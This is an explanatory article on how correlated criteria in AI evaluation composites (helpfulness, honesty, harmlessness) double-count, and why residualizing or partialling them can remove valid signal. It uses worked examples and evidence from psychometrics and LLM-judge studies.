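# Residualizing and orthogonalizing correlated AI evaluation criteria, and the valid signal this can remove

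## What do these corrections do, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Developers and researchers commonly score an AI system's output on several properties, called criteria, and add the scores into a weighted sum, called a composite. They use the composite to rank systems, choose between two answers, or reward a model during training. A typical composite combines ratings for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The ratings come from people or from an LLM judge, which is a large language model that grades the output of other models.

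AI evaluation criteria rarely vary independently. Raters who call an answer helpful tend to call it honest too, and both ratings may rise with the answer's length and with the general capability of the model that wrote it. Some statistical corrections subtract this overlap from the scores, and others change the weights so that it counts for less. But the overlap can be an error in the ratings or a real quality they were supposed to capture, and subtraction removes it in either case.

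### One quality, two votes

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of composite score common in AI evaluation. A judge checks each response against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion has a weight of zero or more, and the judge prefers the response with the larger weighted sum. The weights match the criteria's shares of influence on that sum only if the criteria have equal variance and do not correlate. Otherwise, three criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence.

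The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building indices that rank countries, describes the problem as double counting. Suppose two indicators are collinear (they rise and fall together along a straight line) and enter an index with weights w1 and w2. The one dimension they both measure then has weight w1 + w2. In a medical example from Shen and colleagues, two blood tests, CRP and ESR, both rise with inflammation, so a physician who sees both elevated should not treat them as two independent pieces of evidence.

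Numbers make the effect easier to see. Take a large set of responses, each with three ratings, and standardize every rating so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. Call helpfulness A, honesty B and harmlessness C. Let A and B correlate at 0.8, and let C correlate with neither. The composite is A + B + C. Its variance is the sum of the three variances plus twice the covariance of A and B, or 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The pair supplies 3.6 of that and harmlessness supplies 1. How much this differs from a composite of unrelated criteria depends on the correlation within the pair:

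| Correlation of A and B | Variance of A + B + C | Share from A and B | Share from C | Correlation of composite with A | Correlation of composite with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 67% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 78% | 22% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 80% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 |

All three criteria have the same nominal weight in every row. Their effective weights, meaning their influence after accounting for variances and correlations, become unequal as soon as A and B are correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the composite behaves almost as if A and B were one rating entered twice. An evaluator who thinks A and B are one quality, and wants it to matter as much as harmlessness, was presumably hoping for a 50–50 split.

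This can change which response ranks first. Suppose one response has standardized scores of 1 on helpfulness, 1 on honesty and −1 on harmlessness, while another scores 0, 0 and 0.9. The sums are 1 and 0.9, so the first response ranks higher despite being one standard deviation below average on harmlessness. Averaging helpfulness and honesty into a single score changes the totals to 0 and 0.9, so the second response ranks higher.

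A correlation of 0.8 is high but plausible. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI research agents on consulting tasks, reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.74 among its five reasoning criteria across 210 attempts. For a composite score to be defensible, the benchmark's rubric validation requires that no single criterion dominate the outcome and that each add signal the others do not supply.

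A high correlation does not by itself show that a criterion fails the second requirement. The OECD handbook discusses an index of how ready countries are for electronic business, in which the percentages of firms using the internet and of firms with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. One could treat these as a single fact and reduce their combined weight, or treat using the internet and publishing on it as different aspects of adopting the technology, each deserving full weight. The handbook advises judging double counting from what the indicators mean as well as from the statistics, since different measures of the same aggregate will almost always correlate to some degree.

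### What a regression removes

The correlation between two scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and for standardized scores it equals the average product of the two. A regression of B on A finds the straight line that predicts B from A with the smallest average squared error. When both scores are standardized, the slope of that line is simply their correlation, so the best linear prediction of a response's honesty rating from its helpfulness rating is 0.8A. The residual is whatever the prediction misses:

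B' = B − 0.8A

Replacing B by B' is called residualizing B on A, regressing A out of B, or partialling A out of B. The covariance of B' with A is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so the new score no longer correlates with helpfulness. The variance of B' is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36, so the subtraction has removed 64% of the variance in the honesty ratings. This was the shared variance, the part predictable from helpfulness. B' still correlates with the original honesty rating at 0.6.

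For example, an answer with a helpfulness rating of 1.5 and an honesty rating of 1 has a predicted honesty of 1.2, so its residual is −0.2. An answer with ratings of −1 and −0.5 has a predicted honesty of −0.8, so its residual is +0.3. B' ranks the second answer higher, even though the rater thought the first was much more honest. B' measures how far an answer's honesty rating is above or below the value predicted from its helpfulness rating, rather than honesty itself.

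Subtracting a straight-line fit also removes only linear dependence. If honesty ratings were low for the least and most helpful answers and high in between, B' could have zero correlation with A and still vary systematically with it.

Partial correlation applies the same operation to two scores at once. To find the partial correlation of helpfulness and honesty with length held fixed, an analyst regresses helpfulness on length, regresses honesty on length, and correlates the two residuals. There is a shortcut that needs only the ordinary correlations. Write r for the correlation of helpfulness with honesty, p for that of helpfulness with length, and q for that of honesty with length. The partial correlation is then

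(r − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If r = 0.8 and length correlates at 0.5 with each rating, the partial correlation is 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73, so length accounts for fairly little of the overlap. If length correlates at 0.8 with each rating, the partial correlation drops to 0.44. It reaches zero only when length correlates at about 0.89 with both ratings. In the running example, partialling out harmlessness leaves the correlation between A and B unchanged, because C correlates with neither.

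### Outside the composite and inside it

Residualizing on length and residualizing on helpfulness use the same formula but affect the composite differently. Length is a covariate, a variable outside the composite whose influence the evaluator wants to remove. When an evaluator residualizes the ratings on length, the composite loses everything that length predicted in them, because length has no weight of its own. Helpfulness is a criterion and stays in the composite. When the evaluator residualizes honesty on helpfulness, the overlap is removed from honesty but remains in helpfulness, so the composite counts it once instead of twice.

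Builders of national indices make both kinds of adjustment. The OECD tells them to check whether an indicator depends on gross domestic product or another measure of size, and to adjust for that covariate by scaling by something like population or income, so that small and large countries are comparable. It also discusses double counting, which occurs when the indicators themselves overlap, as A and B do.

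The corrections that AI evaluators use, or could use, fall into a handful of families:

- Pruning drops one of two overlapping criteria, as when Shen and colleagues have a language model discard rubric items that substantially repeat earlier ones.
- Manual reweighting keeps every criterion and gives smaller weights to those that correlate.
- Covariate adjustment residualizes each criterion, or the finished composite, on length, capability or another outside variable.
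- Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization places the criteria in an order and residualizes each one on all those before it, so the result depends on the order.
- Whitening transforms all the criteria together into scores that are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- Factor scoring treats the criteria as reflections of one unobserved common factor and estimates that factor by a weighted sum of them.

### Why two scores correlate

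These procedures work from the scores, without information about why the scores correlate, and a correlation of 0.8 could have quite different causes.

Helpfulness and honesty might share a real cause, general capability. A more capable model knows more, so its answers are more useful and contain fewer false statements, and the two ratings rise together across models even if neither property affects the other. General capability would then be a confounder, a variable that makes two others correlate by causing both.

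Alternatively, one property may produce the other. When an assistant admits that it does not know a drug's safe dose, its answer is more useful than a confident invention because it is honest. Sometimes the effect passes through a variable in between, called a mediator. For example, a better answer is often longer because it explains more, and readers value the explanation. Length then lies on the path from quality to the rating. But raters may also like long answers whether or not they explain anything. A correlation between length and rating fits either explanation, or a mixture of both, so regressing out length could remove real differences in quality along with the bias.

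The remaining possibility is that the correlation arises in the rater. The psychologist Thorndike (1920) studied military officers' ratings of men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He concluded that the officers formed a general feeling about each man and let it influence their ratings of his separate qualities. He called this a halo. Halo in this sense is correlation among ratings that comes from the rater's overall impression and not from the rated properties. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats his figures for one officer who rated 137 cadets: intelligence correlated at .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. For the next three raters, physique correlated on average at .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike thought the correlations "too high and too even" for qualities so different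 in kind. He found a similar result in ratings of schoolteachers, where voice correlated at .63 with intelligence.

Thorndike attributed these correlations partly to "the real facts" and partly to the halo, with chance inaccuracies pulling them towards zero. For pilots, he expected flying skill and ability as an officer to correlate at .40 at the very most, and chance inaccuracies in the ratings would shrink that to about .25. The average correlation across eight raters was .67, and he attributed the excess to the halo. His estimate of the halo therefore depends on his own expectation of .40, and someone who expected a higher correlation would find less halo in the same ratings.

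Later definitions keep the distinction, although it is easy to miss. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) describe Thorndike's halo as a rater's tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which produces high correlations between "ostensibly different" dimensions. A confounder can also produce such correlations. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines halo as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the structure of true ability explains, and notes that raw correlations mostly reflect true ability. Sunkavalli had twelve LLM judges grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on five competencies, then fitted a model that accounts for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each competency. Halo is the average correlation among the residuals of the five competency scores. This works like a partial correlation that controls for estimated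 essay quality instead of length, as above, so errors in estimated quality can distort the halo estimate.

It is unsettled whether LLM judges show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison found halo in the judges at or above the range for trained human raters, but a check using matched scoring instruments found no credible excess. The evidence on how to reduce halo was clearer. Asking a judge to score each competency in a separate call, instead of all five at once, cut it by half. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses judgments of one criterion at a time as its primary measure, citing Thorndike among its reasons.

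Separate calls change how the judge arrives at the scores, so in principle they can weaken the halo while preserving correlations that have a real cause. Some of the halo may remain, since a judge that reads the whole essay in each of five calls can form the same general impression each time. Regression is less selective. If helpfulness (A) and honesty (B) correlate at 0.8, the formula subtracts 0.8A from B and removes 64% of B's variance, whether that variance came from a careless rater, a capable model, or honesty making answers more helpful.

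## Is the variance that criteria share an error or real quality?

The correlation of 0.8 between helpfulness and honesty in the running example could come from the rater or from the answers. It is impossible to tell which from the two sets of ratings alone, because both explanations predict the same numbers.

### Two explanations of the same ratings

Write each rating as a part that the two share plus a part of its own:

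A = √0.8·G + √0.2·a

B = √0.8·G + √0.2·b

Here G, a and b are independent of each other, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Each rating then has variance 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the covariance of A and B is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8, as before. Putting both lines into the residual B' = B − 0.8A gives

B' = 0.2√0.8·G + √0.2·b − 0.8√0.2·a

B' contains only a small part of G, all of b, and a negative multiple of a. Its variance is 0.032 + 0.2 + 0.128 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6.

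Suppose G is a halo effect, where the rater likes an answer and so rates it higher on both criteria, and the answer's true honesty is b alone. The original rating B is a poor measure of honesty, correlating with b at √0.2, or 0.45. The residual is a fairly good one, correlating with b at √0.2 / 0.6, or 0.75.

Now suppose G is real quality. More capable models write answers that are both more helpful and more honest, and B measures honesty exactly, so it correlates with true honesty at 1.0. The covariance of B' with B is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Dividing by the standard deviation of B', which is 0.6, gives a correlation of 0.6, so the same subtraction lowers the correlation with true honesty from 1.0 to 0.6.

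An analyst who has only A and B sees the same means, variances and correlation whether the shared variance is error or real quality, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help distinguish the two.

In actual ratings, the shared variance is probably part halo and part real quality. Let h be the fraction that is halo, and assume that the rest is real quality that belongs to honesty and that the halo is unrelated to this quality. Then B correlates with true honesty at √(1 − 0.8h), and B' correlates with it at (0.36 − 0.16h) / (0.6√(1 − 0.8h)).

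| Halo as a share of the overlap | Original rating's correlation with true honesty | Residual's correlation with true honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Residualizing breaks even when halo accounts for three quarters of the overlap between criteria. Below that share it does harm, so even good evidence of a lot of halo does not by itself justify residualizing. The break-even share is lower when the criteria are less correlated, but it never falls below half.

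In Thorndike's figures for pilots, the observed correlation was .67, but he expected .25. If his guess was right, halo made up roughly 63% of the overlap, which is below the break-even share of about 69% at that correlation. If this simple model also holds, regressing one rating out of the other would have slightly lowered the remaining rating's correlation with the true quality, from 0.76 to 0.73. This calculation assumes that the rest of each rating is free of chance error. Including chance error would make the subtraction look even worse.

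### The dispute over job ratings

Industrial psychologists argued over this subtraction in the 1980s. In 1980, Landy, Vance, Barnes-Farrell and Steele proposed removing halo from job performance ratings by partialing a rater's overall evaluation of an employee out of the ratings on separate dimensions of the job. They claimed that the corrected ratings would be purer criteria for test validation, which checks whether an employment test predicts later job performance.

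R. J. Harvey, C. L. Hulin and K. R. Murphy all published criticisms of the method. In *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982), Murphy argued that it implies that specific aspects of performance should be unrelated to overall performance, and that any correlation between them is rater error. He also argued that it inevitably removes some true score variance, meaning real differences between employees, and objected to the unit of analysis.

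Partialling out an overall rating can remove true score variance even when the ratings contain no halo. Suppose a rater perfectly scores three unrelated dimensions, and the overall rating is their plain average. Each dimension correlates with the average at 0.58 because it makes up a third of it. Partialling out the average removes a third of each dimension's variance and leaves residuals that correlate with each other at −0.5, although the dimensions themselves are unrelated.

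Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to all three critics in *Statistical control of halo*. In response to the methodological points, they suggested ways to estimate more accurately the correlations one should expect among the dimensions. This helps but does not solve the problem, because a correction for halo still requires an estimate of how strongly the qualities are actually correlated.

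*Control of Halo Error* (1985) agreed that partialling may exclude true variance and proposed using multiple regression instead, with halo treated as a suppressor variable. A suppressor improves a prediction because it correlates with the error in another predictor, so subtracting some of it removes some of that error. In the running example, an evaluator would need an independent measure of honesty, such as a fact-check, for a sample of answers. The evaluator would then regress that measure on A and B together to estimate the weight on A from the data.

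The method requires fact-checking, but its fitted weights depend on the cause of the overlap. If all of the overlap is halo, the best predictor of true honesty is proportional to B − 0.8A, the full residual. If none of it is halo, the weight on A is zero and B is unchanged. If half of it is halo, the best predictor is proportional to B − 0.29A, which correlates with true honesty at 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the raw rating and 0.60 for the full residual. In this last case, even the ideal correction improves only slightly on the raw rating, and the standard correction is much worse than leaving the rating alone.

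An outside measure can also test the claim about purer criteria. For example, a company might have employees' scores on a hiring test and their supervisors' ratings. The test should predict the corrected ratings better than the raw ones if partialling removes halo, and worse if it removes real performance. *Obtaining “Purer” or “Poorer” Criteria for Test Validation* (Nathan and Tippins, 1987) investigated the 1980 claim empirically. *Is halo helpful?* (Goffin, Jelley and Wagner, 2003) cites a separate 1990 study by Nathan and Tippins for the idea that halo has benefits in some situations. This is plausible because a supervisor who has rarely seen an employee handle complaints may judge that skill better from a sound overall impression than from two occasions when the employee did badly.

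Later work on job ratings suggested that halo is a poor guide to rating quality. The review *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* found no agreed definition of halo, only weak relations among its measures, and no relation between those measures and the validity or accuracy of ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had separated true halo (real correlation between the dimensions) from the illusory halo that raters add. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found the two unrelated in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*. If that holds generally, the true correlation between two qualities doesn't predict how much halo the raters added.

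### A test with outside raters

Personality researchers had a similar problem with questionnaires. People who describe themselves as calm and sociable may be accurate, or they may be giving the answers that others approve of. Social desirability scales are meant to measure this tendency to give approved answers, and many psychologists used them to correct personality scores.

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-reports of 215 people aged 27 to 89 with their spouses' ratings of them on traits in the domains of neuroticism, extraversion and openness to experience. They then used two social desirability scales to correct the self-reports, which in most cases lowered agreement with the spouses. They concluded that the scales were measuring real traits, and that psychologists should question using them to correct self-reports.

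*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the scales, the Marlowe–Crowne, correlated at −.49 with self-reported neuroticism, and that correcting for it lowered the agreement between self and spouse on neuroticism from .58 to .49. If the scale had measured only self-flattery unrelated to the spouse's rating, the correction should have raised agreement to .58 / √(1 − .49²), or about .67. The test had little power for extraversion and openness, because the scale correlated with them at only .15 and −.13, which left almost nothing to remove.

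Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues doubt that spouses' ratings are unbiased, though. Someone inclined to give socially approved answers may also describe a husband or wife in approved terms. In 70 Icelandic couples, they had both partners fill in the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which is meant to measure this inclination, about themselves. The spouses' own scores correlated at −.27 with their ratings of their partners' neuroticism and at .33 with their ratings of their partners' conscientiousness. A person's own score cannot describe the partner's personality, so they read these correlations as bias. When both partners have this inclination, some of the agreement between their ratings is shared bias, and a correction that works properly will lower that agreement.

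This objection weakens McCrae and Costa's result but does not reverse it. It applies only to couples in which both partners have the habit, and Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to show the effect of the correction. The result may also depend on the setting, since McCrae and Costa's volunteers answered anonymously and had no reason to distort their answers, unlike job applicants.

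In AI evaluation, the outside measure's errors must be independent of the errors in the ratings. A second LLM judge may be a poor choice because, like a spouse, it may share the original rater's errors.

### How strongly LLM judges' scores correlate

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much criteria overlap on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict, all in one pass. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that supposedly distinct criteria behave interchangeably, so five scores carry little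 more information than one.

They treat the collapse as a failure of the judges to tell the criteria apart. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly criticizes LLMs for often conflating dimensions such as fluency and relevance. Psychologists call the missing property discriminant validity, which requires that measures of different things not behave like measures of one thing.

But an accurate judge might also produce a correlation of 0.93 on these models, which ranged from OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. Across a range that wide, accurate scores for correctness, completeness and style would rise together. The rubric also adds some overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following the prompt's instructions on style and formatting, and it states, in the same words for correctness and conciseness, that short answers typically score higher.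 Feuer and colleagues did not test how strongly the real qualities covary, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the correlation, if any, is due to halo.

Conciseness often correlates less with the other criteria than they do with each other. *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a study of automatic summaries of Java code, had a Llama 3 judge rank summaries on five criteria, with 450 observations for each. Four of the criteria correlated with the aggregate ranking at between 0.88 and 0.92, and conciseness at 0.40. These figures are higher than the correlations between criteria, because each criterion is part of the aggregate. If the aggregate is close to an equally weighted sum, the figures are consistent with correlations of roughly 0.8 among the four criteria and under 0.2 between those four and conciseness. So for this judge, at least, the scores did not all reflect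 a single overall impression.

There is better evidence of error from research that compared judges' preferences with external measures. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, while the judges' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores. The variance shared by style and overall scores was therefore a poor guide to those three properties. However, the comparison concerns overall preferences, so it does not show how much of the overlap between criteria such as correctness and completeness is real.

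Partialling out a judge's overall verdict, as the 1980 method would, is also unreliable. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues regressed each judge's overall verdict on its five criterion scores. A linear fit explained 70% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only 7% to 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. No single criterion can share more variance with the verdict than all five do together, so the correction could remove up to 70% of a criterion's variance with GPT-4o-mini and at most 10% with DeepSeek. This difference has little to do with how much halo each judge has.

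### Separating halo from real correlation

Keeping the answers fixed while changing how the judge scores them can partly separate error from real quality, because any fall in the correlation between criteria must then come from the scoring procedure. Sunkavalli compared joint and separate calls in this way with six cheaper judges. The median residual halo was .31 with joint calls and .16 with separate calls, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The drop is probably closer to a minimum than to a full estimate of the halo, since some halo can remain in separate calls, although noisier scores from those calls would also lower the correlation.

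Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tried something similar with correctness, conciseness and style. Scoring each criterion in isolation changed the absolute scores a lot but largely preserved the ranking of the models, so they concluded that scoring everything at once had not caused the collapse. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's finding, because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of answers and mostly reflects large differences in capability, while Sunkavalli's statistic measures what is left within single essays after accounting for their quality.

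Measuring the remaining halo statistically is much harder. In Sunkavalli's study, the correlations among the judges' sub-scores ran from .48 to .79 before he removed estimated quality and from .15 to .49 afterward, so estimated quality accounted for much of the overlap. But the residual correlations, and therefore the amount of halo an evaluator would subtract, depend heavily on how one estimates quality. For the same trained human raters scoring the same English essays, halo was between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the humans alone, and between .36 and .59 when he fitted it to humans and LLM judges together.

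Reducing halo does not guarantee more accurate ratings. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training against rating errors, training in accuracy, both, or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Error training reduced halo but did not change accuracy. Accuracy training improved accuracy, and people who received only that training rated more accurately than people who received both.

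## What does a score measure after another variable has been regressed out?

An evaluator who regresses helpfulness out of honesty will probably still call the result "honesty". That name is misleading even if the original ratings contain no halo. In the running example, where the two ratings correlate at 0.8, an answer rated below average in honesty got a higher residual than one rated much more honest.

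"Honesty beyond what helpfulness predicts" accurately describes the new score, but it is much less clear what property of an answer the score measures.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

Many criteria combine several things. Suppose the honesty rating is the average of two uncorrelated items, factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Accuracy correlates with helpfulness at 0.95 and admitting uncertainty correlates with it at 0.18, so the honesty rating correlates with helpfulness at 0.8. The raw honesty rating correlates with each item at 0.71. After helpfulness is regressed out, the residual correlates at 0.94 with admitting uncertainty and at −0.09 with accuracy. A developer who trained a model on this residual would mostly be rewarding it for saying that it is unsure.

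Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, warn that partialling a heterogeneous measure may remove the variance from some of its parts and leave the rest. They think narrow, reliable measures are safer because it is easier to know what remains after partialling.

Psychologists work out what a scale measures partly from the content of its items and partly from its correlations with other measures, which they call its nomological network. The items are of little help with a residual, because they define the raw score. The correlations are easy to calculate, though. If some outside measure correlates at s with helpfulness and at t with honesty, its correlation with the residual is

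(t − rs) / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty. For example, suppose that scores on a capability benchmark correlate at 0.6 with helpfulness and at 0.4 with honesty. Their correlation with the residual is (0.4 − 0.48) / 0.6, or −0.13. The raw honesty rating rose with capability, and the residual falls slightly with it. When both correlations are positive, the sign flips whenever t is smaller than r times s.

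### Aggression and psychopathy before and after

Lynam and colleagues tested how much partialling changes real scales, using data from 696 men in a minimum security prison. They chose three instruments that each have two correlated subscales:

- The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which interviewers filled in for all the men. Factor 1 covers callous and manipulative traits, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle.
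- The Antisocial Process Screening Device (APSD), a questionnaire that 364 of the men completed. One subscale is for callous and unemotional traits and the other for impulsivity and conduct problems.
- A questionnaire on aggression that the other 332 men completed. Proactive aggression is unprovoked, such as using force to get money, and reactive aggression is a response to a threat or frustration.

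They estimated each subscale's relations with 14 or 16 other measures, mostly of personality traits such as neuroticism, egocentricity and fearlessness, once with the raw subscale and once after partialling out its partner. They compared the two lists of coefficients using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if the coefficients match in size as well as in pattern.

| Instrument | Correlation of its two subscales | Similarity of the two raw subscales | First subscale, raw against residual | Second subscale, raw against residual | Similarity of the two residuals |
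|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression (proactive, reactive) | .80 | .98 | .41 | .87 | .02 |
| APSD (callous, impulsive) | .50 | .94 | .85 | .90 | .53 |
| PCL-R (Factor 1, Factor 2) | .50 | .51 | .20 | .98 | −.47 |

The two aggression subscales correlate with each other as strongly as helpfulness and honesty do in the running example. Before partialling, their relations with the other measures were almost identical, and afterward those relations had nothing in common. In these relations, raw proactive aggression resembled raw reactive aggression (.98) far more than it resembled its own residual (.41), so a researcher studying proactive aggression would have learned more from the raw reactive subscale than from the proactive residual.

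Ten of the 14 coefficients for proactive aggression changed significantly. The coefficient for egocentricity fell from .88 to .28, and the one for fearlessness fell from .37 to roughly zero. The coefficient for coldheartedness rose from a nonsignificant .10 to a significant .34. This increase is the hardest change to interpret, because a relation that appears only after regression has removed part of the original scale's variance cannot be attributed to that scale.

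The two PCL-R factors correlate at .50, so partialling removed 25% of the variance from each, but Factor 2 hardly changed while Factor 1 came to measure something different. The formula above explains why. Partialling subtracts about half of one factor's coefficient from the other's, and Factor 2 had the stronger relations with most of the other measures. For fearlessness, the coefficient was .81 for Factor 2 and .19 for Factor 1. Factor 1 therefore loses .41 and ends up negative, while Factor 2 loses only .09. Dividing the results by 0.75 completes the rescaling and gives −.29 for Factor 1 and .96 for Factor 2, which match the coefficients that Lynam and colleagues report.

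Many theories of psychopathy treat fearlessness as a central trait, so a negative relation with it is awkward for them. Lynam and colleagues point out that it is tempting to cite the raw result where it suits the theory and the residual result elsewhere. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by saying that an honesty score predicts factual accuracy and is independent of helpfulness, when the first is true only of the raw rating and the second only of the residual.

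They do have a possible explanation for why Factor 1's relation to neuroticism went from near zero to negative. Psychopathy is associated with high levels of some parts of neuroticism, like anger and impulsiveness, and low levels of others, like anxiousness. If Factor 1 contains both associations, they cancel out in the raw score. Factor 2 contains mainly the first kind, so subtracting it leaves the association with low anxiousness. The same mechanism applies to the honesty rating made of accuracy and admitted uncertainty.

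Lynam and colleagues deliberately picked highly correlated subscales from the same instrument because they expected the problem to be worst there, and some of the subscales were not very internally consistent. They also computed similarity from unstandardized coefficients, which gives more influence to measures with a wide range of scores. But AI criteria scored by one judge with one rubric are also highly correlated subscales from the same instrument, so such cases may be ordinary in AI evaluation.

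Removing a factor common to several scales can have an even larger effect. *Is the Dark Triad Better Studied Using a Variable- or a Person-Centered Approach?* examines psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which overlap considerably. The factor common to all three correlated at −.61 with agreeableness, but what remained of psychopathy after removing that factor correlated at only −.03. The remaining score presumably doesn't measure what most people mean by psychopathy, since it is almost unrelated to being disagreeable.

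Relations that grow or change a lot after adjustment are fairly common in other research too. Farmus, Weiss and colleagues found them in roughly 20% of instances, both in 80 psychology articles and in 925 statistical models of a clinical dataset. They focused on studies that measure people before and after some event.

### Can experts guess what a residual measures?

Knowing the original criteria well may not be enough to work out what a residual means. *Perils of Partialing* (2026) tested whether researchers in clinical, social and personality psychology could estimate how variables would correlate with basic personality traits after partialling. It used two pairs of variables, anxiety with depression and antisocial with borderline personality disorder. The researchers' estimates were poor overall, and their accuracy depended on how strongly the paired variables correlated and how much partialling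 had changed their relations with the traits.

*Perils of Partialing* (2025), an earlier abstract for the same study, describes a plan to give the experts the raw correlations of the variables with each other and with the traits. Putting those correlations into the formula above gives the exact answer. So if the study followed this plan, the experts had all the information they needed, and their intuitions were still wrong. An evaluator who residualizes honesty on helpfulness should therefore calculate what the result correlates with before trusting a verbal description of it.

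A simpler check is to report how much variance the residual still shares with the original score. *Important considerations in using statistical procedures to control for nuisance variables* recommends this because it makes people ask whether the two scores reflect the same construct. The shared proportion is 1 − r², or 36% in the running example. This check is not sufficient, because each PCL-R factor shared 75% of its variance with its residual, but only one kept its meaning.

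The check can also reveal the opposite problem, that a residual is still mostly the original score under a new name. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* discusses researchers who regress cognitive test scores on a measure of brain damage and call the residual "resilience". The residual does not correlate with the damage, but it almost certainly still correlates with the test scores. If the damage correlates with the scores at only −0.3, the residual correlates with them at 0.95, so a finding about "resilience" is mostly a finding about ordinary test performance. Similarly, residualizing a safety score on a covariate that barely predicts it does little to change what the score measures.

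Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, reviewed the use of partialling in clinical psychology and used two simulations to show that it can distort a variable and its relations with other variables. They concluded that partialling is ill-advised "with rare exception", and that the best alternative is to define and measure constructs in a way that makes it unnecessary. For an AI evaluator, this might mean splitting a vague honesty criterion into false statements and admissions of uncertainty, and scoring each directly.

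This is a stronger position than Lynam and Hoyle took in 2006, when they and Newman said they did not object to every use of partialling. They considered partialling fairly easy to interpret when the measures are internally consistent, correlate weakly or moderately, and have no relations that grow or reverse after the adjustment. They also accepted relations that did grow or reverse if a good theory could explain them. Two broad criteria that correlate at 0.8 fail the condition of weak or moderate correlation, but a narrow, reliable score residualized on a weakly related covariate might meet all three conditions.

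### Why residuals are noisier

Regressing out another variable also makes a score less reliable. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't chance error, and it equals the expected correlation between two independent repetitions of the measurement. The helpfulness and honesty ratings have reliabilities ρA and ρB. Both ratings have variance 1, so their error variances are 1 − ρA and 1 − ρB.

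The residual B' = B − rA contains all of the error in B, plus r times the error in A. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

error variance of B' = (1 − ρB) + r²(1 − ρA)

The total variance of B' is 1 − r², so its reliability is

1 − [(1 − ρB) + r²(1 − ρA)] / (1 − r²)

Suppose two standardized ratings each have a reliability of 0.9, which is very good, and correlate at r = 0.8. Regressing one out of the other leaves a residual with a variance of 0.36, of which 0.1 + 0.064 = 0.164 is error. The reliability of the residual is therefore about 0.54. The reliable variance has fallen from 0.90 to about 0.20, and the error variance has risen from 0.10 to about 0.16.

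| Correlation of the two ratings | Residual's reliability if both ratings have 0.9 | Residual's reliability if both ratings have 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.8, the residual from regressing one on the other is almost entirely noise. Ratings with that much error could only correlate at 0.8 if their error-free parts were perfectly correlated, which would leave no signal specific to honesty.

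If every answer were rated twice and the scores were normally distributed, a reliability of 0.9 would mean that about 14% of pairs of answers swap order between the two ratings. At a reliability of 0.54, about 32% would swap, compared with 50% if the scores were pure noise.

Lynam and colleagues give a simpler formula, (ρ − r²) / (1 − r²), which accounts only for error in the score being residualized. In the running example it gives 0.72 instead of 0.54. The higher figure is correct if an evaluator repeats the honesty ratings but reuses the old helpfulness ratings. It is too high if both sets of ratings are new, as they would be for a new set of answers.

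The formula also assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. A judge that misreads an answer might lower both ratings, and part of this shared error would cancel in the subtraction, making the residual more reliable than the formula predicts. Scoring each criterion in a separate call helps reduce halo, but it probably also makes the errors more independent, so less of the error cancels.

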